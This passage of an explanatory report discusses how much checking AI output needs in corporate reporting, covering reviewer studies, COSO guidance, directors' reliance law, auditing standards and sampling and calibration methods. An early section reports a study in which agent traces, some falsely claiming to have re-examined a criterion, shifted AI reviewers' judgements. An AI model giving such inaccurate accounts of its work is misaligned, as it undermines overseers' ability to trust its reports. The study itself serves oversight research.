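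An AI reviewer also reacts to how the work is presented. AI agents often attach a trace, an account of the steps they claim to have taken. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a thorough-looking trace makes the reviewer miss errors, using five models and 19 compliance tasks.

In each task, an AI assistant recommended a restaurant to a user who wanted, for example, an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The recommendation either met all the user's criteria or broke exactly one. The reviewing model saw excerpts from customer reviews, which always included the evidence of any violation, and had to accept or reject the recommendation.

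The researchers varied only the presentation. The trace had four levels:

- no trace
- a short summary in four steps
- a detailed check of each criterion
- the detailed check plus a claim to have re-examined one criterion in particular, which was false when that criterion was the one violated.

In half of the trials, a label also stated which restaurant each excerpt described. Running every combination three times produced 4,560 judgements, of which 4,551 were usable.

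The models rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the wrong recommendations at every level of trace, and 98% of the time they named the criterion that was actually violated. But they also rejected many correct recommendations. Without labels, the false-alarm rate across all models rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the most elaborate one. It rose most in the three models whose developers publish their weights:

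| Model | No labels: no trace | No labels: most elaborate trace | Labels: no trace | Labels: most elaborate trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |

False-alarm rates without labels rose from 22% to 30% for one Claude Opus model from Anthropic and from 26% to 37% for another, but neither trend was statistically significant.

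Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes. If *H* is the share of errors that a reviewer rejects, *F* is the share of correct work that it rejects, and *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, then:

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer tells good work from bad. The criterion measures how much doubt the reviewer needs before rejecting work, and a more negative value means less doubt is needed. The models' sensitivity hardly changed between no trace and the most elaborate one (2.42 to 2.68), but their criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, which means they rejected work more readily.

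Without labels, the model's stated reason for about 60% of false alarms was that it could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Labels eliminated that reason and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. Even with labels, longer traces still increased false alarms in the three open models. In many of the remaining rejections, the model treated a criterion as violated because no review confirmed it. Qwen's confidence did not help identify its false alarms, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

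False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a similar reviewer checked the manufacturer's 2,000 figures, ten of which were wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 39%, it would reject 776 correct figures along with the ten errors. At 60%, it would reject 1,194 correct figures, and employees would have to recheck more than half of the table. The manufacturer could reduce the problem by attaching each figure to its invoice and leaving out the extraction tool's description of how thoroughly it checked its work.

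The near-perfect catch rate applies only to errors that can be detected from the material shown to the reviewer. It would not apply to the second electricity meter, whose readings were missing from the table. Nineteen tasks about restaurants are also a narrow basis for predicting how models would review financial reports.

### Blind spots that models share

Two AI reviewers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 10% if they missed the same errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make similar errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies.

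One reason is that many models learn from much the same text and go through similar further training. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that an organisation that finds a weakness in one model should test related models for the same weakness. Models may also favour their own work. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models rated their own output more highly because it was more familiar.

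A model from a different company is still likely to be a better reviewer than the same model run again, but it isn't as independent as a second doctor from another hospital might be. If all three models behind Qazi's traffic light misunderstood a rare disease in the same way, the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis. An organisation can estimate this risk by planting errors and counting how many both models miss.

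### Skipped checks and regulatory fines

A 2026 survey found that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine (Hodge, 2026, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*). *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey, of sustainability, compliance, safety and legal professionals at multinational companies. It found that 40% of compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without an expert's review. The survey seems to come from Enhesa, which sells information about regulatory changes and so has an interest in the result.

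The link between skipped checks and fines is a correlation, and understaffing alone could produce it. Suppose 100 understaffed companies each have a 20% risk of a fine and 100 well-staffed ones a 2% risk, whether or not they check their AI output. If 80 of the understaffed companies and 20 of the well-staffed ones skip checks, the expected number of fines is 16.4 among the 100 companies that skip checks and 5.6 among the 100 that don't. Companies that skip checks would be nearly three times as likely to be fined, even though checking had no effect. Some fines may also predate the company's use of AI. Skipped checks plausibly cause some fines, but this survey can't show how many.

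### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Mandatory review could make the results worse if an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the person who checks it. When the two disagree and one of them is right, it must usually be the AI, so a reviewer who always imposes their own view will do more harm than good. Even a careful reviewer can do harm when errors are rare. If the manufacturer's tool gets ten of 2,000 figures wrong, an employee who corrects half of those errors but wrongly changes one in every 200 correct figures will fix five errors and introduce about ten.

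The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of them use a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. However, the physicians were consulting the model rather than reviewing its finished work, and the researchers had prepared the prompt used when the model worked alone.

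One reply to the argument against review is that people and AI make different errors. A site manager may be far worse than the tool at reading invoices but still know that the site has a second meter. The physicians could delete the invented splint without being better writers than the AI, because they could compare the draft with what had happened. In cases like these, the reviewer settles the disagreement with evidence rather than another opinion. The argument is therefore much stronger for diagnoses and forecasts, which a reviewer often can't verify at the time, than for figures that can be checked against an invoice.

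Another reply is that someone must be accountable. That is a good reason to have a named person answer for the decision to use the tool, but it does not require that person to examine every output. If reviewers rarely find anything, Green's criticism applies and they are mainly there to take the blame.

Human review may also reveal systematic failures. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, record consultations and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally flag missing information in all three tasks, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern in any one of them. When the hospital combines the reports, it discovers that the model omits information whenever the input exceeds a certain length, and it can fix the problem everywhere. Finding such patterns requires people to report errors and someone to collect the reports, but it may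 not require a person to read every summary. The researchers suggest automated screening with human review of flagged cases, and expect very high-risk uses to still need human oversight of each task.

These replies justify some human review almost everywhere, but review of every output only where reviewers have evidence that the AI lacks or can easily check its work against a source. The law may still require a person in each decision about an individual, for reasons of fairness that don't depend on how many errors reviewers catch. Elsewhere, an organisation can test whether its review helps. The manufacturer could plant 50 wrong figures in a copy of its energy table, give the copy to the usual reviewer with the usual deadline, and count both the errors the reviewer finds and the correct figures the reviewer changes.

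## When reliance on AI output is justified

Even if the manufacturer knows how often its tool errs and how many errors its reviewers catch, it still has to decide which figures to accept without redoing the work. Company directors and auditors have long had to make the same decision about other people's work, and the law and professional standards set conditions for when they can rely on it. No such rules exist specifically for AI, but a US guide from February 2026 defines what relying on AI means.

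### What counts as reliance

The definition comes from COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body sponsored by five US accounting and finance associations. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes COSO's framework as the one companies most commonly use to evaluate their controls over financial reporting. A control is a step that prevents or catches errors, such as matching each accounting entry to a supporting document.

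COSO says managers rely on AI when they depend on its output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. For example, managers are relying on AI if it matches accounting entries to documents and they approve the entries after looking only at its output. COSO does not count it as reliance when AI suggests the matches and the employee responsible for the control redoes all or a sample of them and documents the review.

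The first company has to meet the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. It has to document the prompt, the configuration and the model version, explain how it chose any sample and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. The second company may need less evidence.

COSO's treatment of samples is questionable. If the employee redoes 100 of 2,000 matches, the other 1,900 come from the AI, and the company accepts them because the sample looked good. Reliance is therefore better defined as using AI output as part of the basis for a statement or decision without redoing the work behind it. On this definition, the company relies on the AI for 1,900 matches. It should record the model version in this case too, because the sample is weak evidence about the rest if the model changed halfway through.

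A company can use AI without relying on it. Suppose the manufacturer's tool suggests that a site may have a second meter, and an employee phones the site manager and writes down the reading. The figure in the statement then depends on the call. Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude. An employee who trusts the tool may still check every figure, and a deadline that evening may lead someone who distrusts it to accept them all. One test of reliance is whether the statement would still have enough support without the AI output.

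### Treating outputs as claims

COSO advises companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation, because an output can sound confident and still be wrong. When a tool extracts 48,200 kilowatt-hours from an invoice, the claim to validate is that the invoice shows this number for this site and month. Human checking should be proportionate to the risk, which depends on how much damage an error could do, how quickly it could spread and how hard it would be to detect.

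COSO sorts uses of AI into eight capability types because different uses produce different claims. The table applies each type to the manufacturer and gives one of the controls COSO suggests.

| Capability type | Example at the manufacturer | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading energy use from invoices | A person reviews fields with low confidence scores |
| Data transformation and integration | Converting gas bills to one unit | Staff compare the data before and after conversion |
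| Transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching energy invoices to payments | Staff periodically redo the matching by hand |
| Workflow orchestration | Finding missing invoices and assigning follow-up work | Staff simulate changes before using them |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight | Explaining why gas use fell | The output cites sources, and reviewers record disagreements |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Flagging unusual consumption | Staff test the detection against past cases |
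| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Summarising site managers' notes | Staff check that the sources are complete and current |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helping an employee write a formula | The employee verifies it before official use |

COSO also lists five ways to validate outputs:

- Human review ranges from redoing all the work to checking a sample of exceptions.
- Performance testing runs the tool on test cases, including unusual ones, to measure its accuracy and completeness.
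- Multi-model validation compares the output with that of other models or of a conventional algorithm.
- Data monitoring looks for anomalies and gradual changes in the output.
- Third-party validation has an outsider review or certify the tool or its output.

One method can only partly replace another, as with the FRC's four sources of confidence. COSO lets the company decide how to combine them, and Deloitte advises against treating the guidance as a set of rules.

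### Directors' reliance on other people

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the state's *General Corporation Law* protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on outsiders if the company selected them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their expertise. By 2010, Delaware had protected directors' reliance on experts for more than six decades (Uebler, 2010). The section does not protect officers, so a CFO cannot use it to defend a Sarbanes-Oxley certification.

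Australia's section 189 is more demanding. The director must first make an independent assessment of the information or advice and then rely on it in good faith. If it comes from an employee, the director must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the employee is reliable and competent in the matter. A court then presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless the other side proves otherwise.

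The Centro case shows that directors can rely on other people's work only up to a point. In 2007 the shopping-centre group Centro Properties classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. It also failed to disclose guarantees of about US$1.75 billion for an associated company's short-term debts. The directors approved the accounts after management and the auditors had worked on them. Justice Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia held in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011) that the directors had breached their duty of care.

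The directors knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees, and a careful reading would have led them to question the accounts. Nobody suggested that they were dishonest or had reason to distrust the people they relied on. Middleton accepted that directors can leave the bookkeeping to others and need not master every accounting standard. But directors still have to read and understand the accounts and compare them with what they know about the company.

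The Centro directors had cited a New Zealand case about Feltex, a carpet maker that had also misclassified a bank loan. The judge in that case found that Feltex's directors could rely on specialist advice because the mistake concerned complex new accounting standards. Middleton did not reject that decision but thought the concepts in Centro were not complicated. Under this approach, the manufacturer's directors would not have to compare invoices with the energy table. But if they knew that the largest furnace had stood idle for two months, they would have to question a draft that credited new insulation for the fall in gas use.

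### Do these protections cover AI?

Neither section 141(e) nor section 189 mentions AI, and no court appears to have extended either section to AI. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided even the related question of when a board is liable for failing to oversee AI risks. California's rule also lists the people directors may rely on, according to JD Supra.

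Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, doubts that the Australian protections cover AI output directly. In the lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026) points out that section 189 requires a person to have given or prepared the information. A director may also be unable to assess advice independently when nobody can know the data or reasoning behind it. Another section lets directors delegate powers to a person, but Bell says "there is no power to delegate to AI". His views in the lecture do not bind a court.

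AI output can still reach the board through someone the law covers. If the manufacturer's CFO presents an AI-drafted report, a Delaware director could argue that it is an officer's report. A director could even argue that an AI-produced energy table is a company record, since section 141(e) does not specify who or what must create such records. A court might accept either argument, but the director would still need to have relied in good faith. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that Delaware law does not protect blind reliance.

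Bell suggests that a director in Australia who relies on an employee or expert may need grounds to believe that person is competent in using AI as well as in the subject. It is unclear what happens if the person simply passes on the AI's answer. Bell thinks boards could require managers to disclose when they used AI for a board paper, how they verified the output and whether they consider it reliable.

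Italian law professors Maria Lucia Passador and Maria Lillà Montagnani want to make such conditions explicit. They would protect only directors who question AI tools, demand traceable output and document why they relied on it, according to Board Agenda's *Directors should be liable for AI boardroom use* (2026).

### Auditors and accountants

Auditors follow a stricter procedure when they use an expert's work. Suppose the manufacturer's auditor hires an engineer to value a specialised furnace. Under the international standard ISA 620, the auditor first evaluates whether the engineer has the necessary competence, capabilities and objectivity. The auditor then evaluates whether the valuation is adequate for the audit, since even a competent engineer can use the wrong data.

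The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains a change to this standard. For audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, the standard expressly forbids auditors to use the work of an expert who lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. The old text only implied this. The board added the same ban to ISAE 3000, which covers other kinds of assurance, but left the sustainability standard ISSA 5000 unchanged.

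ISA 620 defines an expert as an individual or organisation, so an AI tool is not one. A company can still use the standard's two steps as a model, first certifying the tool and then judging whether a particular output is good enough for its purpose. Objectivity also matters, because a vendor that tests its own tool has an interest in the result.

The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) applies to accountants inside companies as well as auditors. ICAS's *IESBA revises Code of Ethics to respond to transformative effects of technology* says that the code requires accountants who intend to use a technology's output when preparing information to use professional judgement to decide what precautions, if any, to take. Under a 2022 draft described in APESB's *Summary of proposed Technology-related Revisions to the IESBA* (2022), they would have had to consider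 whether they could understand the output in its context.

IESBA's staff guidance of July 2026 expects accountants to understand a technology well enough to judge whether they can rely on its output, according to ICAS's *IESBA issues guidance on the ethical implications of emerging technologies*. How much understanding that takes is unsettled. IESBA director Rui Peres Jorge listed it among the questions the board could not answer alone in *Ethics is not the constraint on AI assurance. It is the foundation* (2026). IESBA planned separate AI guidance for the last quarter of 2026, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*.

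### The argument for treating AI like a competent delegate

A director may rely on a competent site manager without redoing the manager's work. One could argue that a tested AI tool deserves the same treatment if four things are true of both:

- The company knows that they are competent at the task.
- Their track record comes from similar work.
- They will continue to perform as they did before.
- Someone is answerable for their mistakes.

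The argument that a tool's competence can be known is fairly strong. The manufacturer can run its tool on 1,000 old invoices and count the errors, which few employers would do with a site manager. But a test is weaker evidence of a tool's other abilities than of a person's. A manager who can read an invoice will usually notice that it belongs to another company, while a tool may read every number correctly and miss this. COSO suggests sending outputs with low confidence scores to a person. That works only if the scores are lower when the tool is wrong, which was not true of one model in Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment.

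A track record can mislead if the new work differs from the old. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team's tool found termination clauses accurately in clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes. Suppose the manufacturer's tool misreads 0.2% of figures on clean invoices and 10% on scans. If 5% of the test invoices are scans, its overall error rate is:

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.69%

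The manufacturer would expect about 14 errors in 2,000 figures. If 30% of this year's invoices are scans, the error rate rises to 3.14%, or about 63 errors, although the tool has not changed. The manufacturer can avoid this surprise by measuring accuracy separately for each type of invoice.

Stable behaviour is harder to guarantee because vendors update their models. In COSO's legal case, a vendor's update to its character-recognition software made the results worse. Quarterly monitoring detected the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. However, a fault introduced just after a quarterly check could go unnoticed for almost three months, and restoring the old version does not correct the clauses the tool has already misread. A company can reduce this risk by staying on one version of the model and repeating its tests before accepting an update. A tool that stays on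 one version may even be more consistent than an employee, who can get tired or leave.

Changes in the business can also cause errors. In another of COSO's cases, AI estimated monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly expense, and accountants found the omission only when they compared the month's results with their expectations. A person could make the same mistake, but might have heard about the change.

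The comparison with a delegate also leaves out how errors can repeat at scale. Suppose a supplier's 200 invoices state energy use in megawatt-hours, and anyone who overlooks the unit records figures 1,000 times too small. Ten site managers read 20 invoices each, and each manager has an independent 10% chance of overlooking the unit. On average, 20 figures will be wrong, but the chance that all 200 are wrong is one in ten billion. If a single tool reads all the invoices, and has a 10% chance of making the mistake on every one and otherwise makes it on none, the average is again 20, but the chance that all 200 are wrong is 10%.

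The tool's mistake is easier to find, though, because checking one invoice from that supplier would reveal it. The company could then correct all 200 figures. Checking one manager's invoice would reveal little about the other nine managers. Errors at scale are therefore a reason to check an invoice from every supplier and in every format before accepting the batch, but not a reason to avoid the tool altogether.

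The comparison with a human adviser fails because an AI tool cannot be held accountable for its output. The law firm Goodwin (2026) argues that Delaware's protection for reliance assumes that someone is accountable for the information. A professional who later discovers a mistake may have a duty to report it, but an AI tool has none. Better Boards' *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care.

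Companies already rely on spreadsheets and meters, which, like AI, can't be held accountable, but they also rely on someone to choose and maintain them. This comparison justifies accepting some of a tested AI tool's work without redoing it, but only if a person answers for that decision. COSO similarly wants each AI tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it and responsibility for the results. A legal analysis on Mondaq says that Delaware boards must rely on the people who use and validate the AI.

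### Proportionate reliance

Proportionate reliance is reliance limited to what the tested quality of the output and the consequences of error justify. The comparison with directors, auditors and delegates suggests four conditions:

- The tests used the same version of the tool on similar material.
- After all other checks, the remaining errors are unlikely to be material.
- The people who rely on the output have compared it with what they know and followed up any warning signs.
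- A named person is responsible for the decision to rely on it and can stop the tool's use.

The same tool can meet these conditions for one purpose but not another. Ten errors in 2,000 figures may not matter in an internal estimate of next month's energy bill, but one of them could be material in the published statement if it affects the site with the highest emissions.

The main weakness of proportionate checking is that a company could call almost any amount of checking proportionate. This is harder if, before seeing the test results, the company sets a limit on how much error it can tolerate. If the results are worse than the limit, it then has to add checks or stop relying on the tool.

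### Extraction, calculation and narrative

The manufacturer can rely on the tool to extract many individual figures. The manufacturer should test the tool on each common invoice format and have employees check invoices in new formats, the largest figures and a sample of the rest. An employee still needs the independent list of meters to find omissions such as the second electricity meter.

The manufacturer has little reason to rely on generative AI for the calculation. COSO notes that conventional automation is sometimes more reliable, and a spreadsheet can multiply and add 2,000 figures instantly. If AI writes the formulas, an employee can test them on a few sites with known totals. Someone should also compare every emission factor with its official source, since there are only a few and each affects many figures. Using 0.25 instead of 0.2 kilograms per kilowatt-hour would overstate all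 emissions from electricity by 25%.

Ordinary software can check the numbers in the narrative against the table, but an employee still has to check the wording against the site managers' notes.

Even if the tool explained last year's changes correctly, that is weak evidence that it is right about whether insulation or the idle furnace caused this year's 6% fall in gas use. The manufacturer can use the AI's wording, but should ask the site manager what caused the fall and check the furnace's operating records. If nobody can establish the cause, the manufacturer can report the fall in the statement without explaining it.

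## How to calculate the amount of checking

Once the manufacturer has decided how much error it can tolerate, it has to work out how many errors each kind of check would leave among its 2,000 figures and how much each check would cost. The manufacturer's error rates, catch rates and costs are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own.

### Errors left after review

Residual error is the error that remains after all checks. It depends on the number of figures *N*, the AI's error rate *e* and the reviewer's catch rate *c*:

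errors left = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a table has 2,000 figures, the tool gets 2% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The table starts with 40 errors, and 16 remain after the review (2,000 × 0.02 × 0.4).

A second reviewer with the same catch rate would miss 40% of those 16 errors, or 6.4 on average, if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. They are probably related, because the errors the first reviewer missed tend to be hard to spot. If the second reviewer finds only a fifth of them, 12.8 remain. Halving the tool's error rate would help the manufacturer more, leaving 8 errors after a single review.

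Sánchez found in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) that even AI models from different companies tend to get the same questions wrong. Models from six companies answered 41 questions about financial documents, and the average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 under one grading method and 0.21 under another.

### How many figures to sample

After the review, the manufacturer could check a random sample to test whether the error rate is below its limit. If a share *p* of the figures is wrong, the chance that *n* random figures include no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The manufacturer wants a sample large enough that this chance is only 5% when the error rate is at the limit:

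*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The manufacturer needs to check 299 figures for a limit of 1%, or 59 for a limit of 5%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which estimates the sample size by dividing 3 by the limit. If the sample contains no errors, the manufacturer can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the limit. This means that a table with an error rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

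US auditors use nearly the same numbers. In an example from the PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control tests 60 items. The auditor may accept the result if there are no failures, but may conclude that the risk is too high if there are two or more.

The formula assumes a very large table. In a table of 2,000 figures, each correct figure the employee draws slightly raises the share of errors among the rest, so checking 277 figures is enough for the 1% limit, compared with 296 in a table of 20,000. The size of the table hardly affects the size of the sample, so checking a fixed 10% of every table would be too little for small tables and more than necessary for large ones.

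The formula also holds only if the employee recognises every error in the sample. An employee who catches only 60% of errors would need to check 498 figures instead of 299. The PCAOB treats this as a separate risk, because an auditor can examine every item and still overlook a mistake. The employee checking the sample should therefore work more slowly than the first reviewer, and could read each invoice before looking at the tool's figure.

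A table that only just meets the limit will usually fail the test. The 16 errors left after one review are 0.8% of the table, below the 1% limit, but a sample of 277 has only about a 9% chance of missing them all. With six errors left, the chance is about 41%. After a failed test, the manufacturer should find out what caused the error before deciding what else to check, because a misread unit may affect every invoice from a supplier, while a smudged digit may affect only one figure.

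### Rare but large errors

Suppose the company reports 50,000 tonnes of emissions, but one misread figure overstates the total by 1,000 tonnes. A random sample of 277 figures has a 14% chance of including that one. If the other 1,999 figures are correct, the table meets the 1% limit even though its total is 2% too high.

Auditors respond with monetary-unit sampling, which gives every pound in the accounts the same chance of selection, so larger items are more likely to be selected. The manufacturer can do the same with tonnes. If it lists the figures with a running total, picks a random starting point and selects the figure containing every 500th tonne, it makes 100 selections. A figure of 50 tonnes has a 10% chance of selection, and any figure of 500 tonnes or more is certain to be selected, including the one that is 1,000 tonnes too high.

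This method often misses figures that are much too small. If the tool reads megawatt-hours as kilowatt-hours, it records a site's 1,000 tonnes as one tonne, and that figure has a 0.2% chance of being selected. The manufacturer could instead weight the selection by last year's emissions, which don't contain this year's mistake.

Stratified sampling means dividing the figures into groups and checking some more heavily. The manufacturer might check the 40 largest figures, all 60 from a new supplier, and a random sample of the other 1,900. The PCAOB similarly wants auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could contain a material error by itself. An employee can also pick out figures that look odd, which may find more errors per hour, but the manufacturer can't use the result to estimate the error rate in the rest of the table.

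EU rules already set figures for proportionate checking. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out sampling methods for national authorities that audit spending from EU funds, with a maximum tolerable error of 2% of expenditure. An authority that judges the controls to be highly reliable can sample at a confidence level of 60%, but it needs at least 90% if it judges them unreliable. Under the regulation's two-sided method, raising the level from 60% to 90% makes the sample almost four times as large if nothing else changes. The regulation gives the audit risk model legal force, but the authority still has to judge how reliable the controls are.

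The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) lets outside verifiers of companies in the EU's emissions trading system use sampling only if their risk analysis justifies it. *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), the Commission's guidance on the previous version of these rules, suggests checking all fuel invoices when there are as few as 12. It does not let verifiers combine data from several sites into one sample, so a manufacturer with ten sites would need ten samples.

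### Can the tool tell which figures are doubtful?

The manufacturer could have people check the figures with the lowest confidence scores instead of a random sample, provided that the tool's scores are a good guide to its errors.

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

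Some later models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing this way. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test.

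To find errors, the manufacturer needs a confidence score that ranks correct figures above wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. If the manufacturer's tool gave every figure a confidence of 98%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% of its figures are wrong, but nobody could tell which 40 to check. A common measure of ranking, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct figure has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

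A model can rank its answers usefully even when its stated probabilities are far off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model attempted 87 open mathematical conjectures. On average it estimated its chance of success at 62%, but it solved only 10%. Its AUROC was still 0.71, which means that a conjecture it solved had about a 71% chance of being rated above one it didn't. Confidence is not always useful for ranking, though. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which text a teenager had written, and for five of them confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when they were wrong. The task is narrow, but a company that had people check only the low-confidence answers from those five models could expect to catch no more errors than if it had picked the same number at random.

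On financial documents, how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones depends on the model. When Sánchez gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only the documents it needed, the model rated all 123 of its answers at 90–100% confidence, and 82.9% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 separated them better, getting 94.8% of the answers it rated in that range right, compared with 65% of those it rated at 80–89%.

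The closest test to the manufacturer's case comes from the Singapore bank OCBC. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues had two fairly small models extract fields from invoices and advertising order forms. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55–0.74. Measuring how often a model's five readings of each document agreed was no better overall, because a model that misunderstands a layout makes the same mistake every time.

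The researchers then trained a separate scoring program on whether the value was legible, whether it appeared in the usual place for that field on similar documents, and whether it passed checks such as net plus tax equalling the gross amount. They also compared the two models' readings. The new score had an AUROC above 0.9. With a target of at most 10% errors among accepted fields, the bank could accept 49–72% of fields without review, compared with 0.1–7.0% using the models' own confidence.

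A 10% error rate would be far too high for the manufacturer, whose tool gets only 2% wrong before any review. The models were tested on harder documents, from which they extracted 52–64% of fields correctly. With a target error rate of 5%, the share that needed no review fell to 28% on the real invoices.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a method for setting thresholds with a stated error guarantee. In its basic form, the tool returns a set of possible readings. For a blurred invoice the set might be 48,200 and 43,200. The manufacturer chooses how often the set may leave out the right reading, say 5% of the time, and follows the steps that *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes:

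1. It collects old figures with known answers, say 999 of them.
2. It calculates a misfit score for each, which is high when the tool considered the right answer unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 950th as the threshold, because 95% of 999 + 1 is 950.
4. For a new figure, the tool returns every reading whose misfit is no higher than the threshold.

The set will then include the right reading at least 95% of the time on average, however accurate the model is, but a less accurate model will return larger sets. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that the guarantee held in every setting, but with inaccurate models the sets often included most or all of the possible answers.

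The manufacturer needs a limit on errors among the figures it accepts without review. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, describes the usual rule, which is to choose the lowest confidence threshold for which

(1 + accepted figures that are wrong) ÷ (1 + accepted figures) ≤ limit

Adding one to each number guards against a set of old figures that happens to contain unusually few errors. Suppose the manufacturer tests two thresholds on 1,000 old figures, with an error limit of 1%. At a score of 90, it would accept 850 figures, nine of them wrong, and the rule gives 10 ÷ 851, or 1.2%, which is over the limit. At 95, it would accept 700, three of them wrong, which gives 4 ÷ 701, or 0.6%, so the manufacturer chooses 95.

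If this year's 2,000 figures are similar, the tool will accept about 1,400 with six errors and send 600 with 34 errors to a reviewer. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors will miss 13.6 of the 34, so about 20 errors will remain in the whole table. Reviewing all 2,000 figures at the same rate would leave 16. The threshold therefore reduces the number of figures to review by 70% but leaves about four more errors. The reviewer may catch more than 60%, because about one in 18 of the figures sent for review is wrong, compared with one in 50 in the whole table, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones.

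Gurram tested such rules on 800 receipts read by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. With a limit of 10%, the most practical version accepted about 32% of fields, of which an average of 9.6% were wrong. But when Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the error rate exceeded 10% in almost half of the splits. The guarantee covers only the average over many such trials, so the error rate in a company's single annual statement could still exceed the limit.

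A stronger promise, that the error rate would stay within the limit with 90% confidence, cut the accepted share to 17%. That figure assumed that errors were independent, but errors on one receipt tend to occur together, so a batch of fields contained only about half as much information as its size suggested. Correcting for this lowered the accepted share to 14%, and the strictest method, which treated each receipt as a single observation, lowered it to 6%. The manufacturer would face the same problem if it sampled whole invoices and counted every figure on them as a separate check.

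These error rates may be overstated. When three people checked 149 fields accepted by the practical version, they found only two wrong. The automatic labels had counted some correct fields as errors, which made the threshold stricter than necessary.

Even with a guarantee, the choice of threshold is limited because models tend to repeat the same few confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that this left only about 15 to 22 usable thresholds. If 400 of the manufacturer's figures have a score of exactly 95, the manufacturer has to accept all of them or none.

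### When the invoices change

All these guarantees assume that the old and new figures are alike, as if a single set had been split at random into two. The manufacturer breaks this assumption when it adds a supplier, scans more of its invoices or changes the model.

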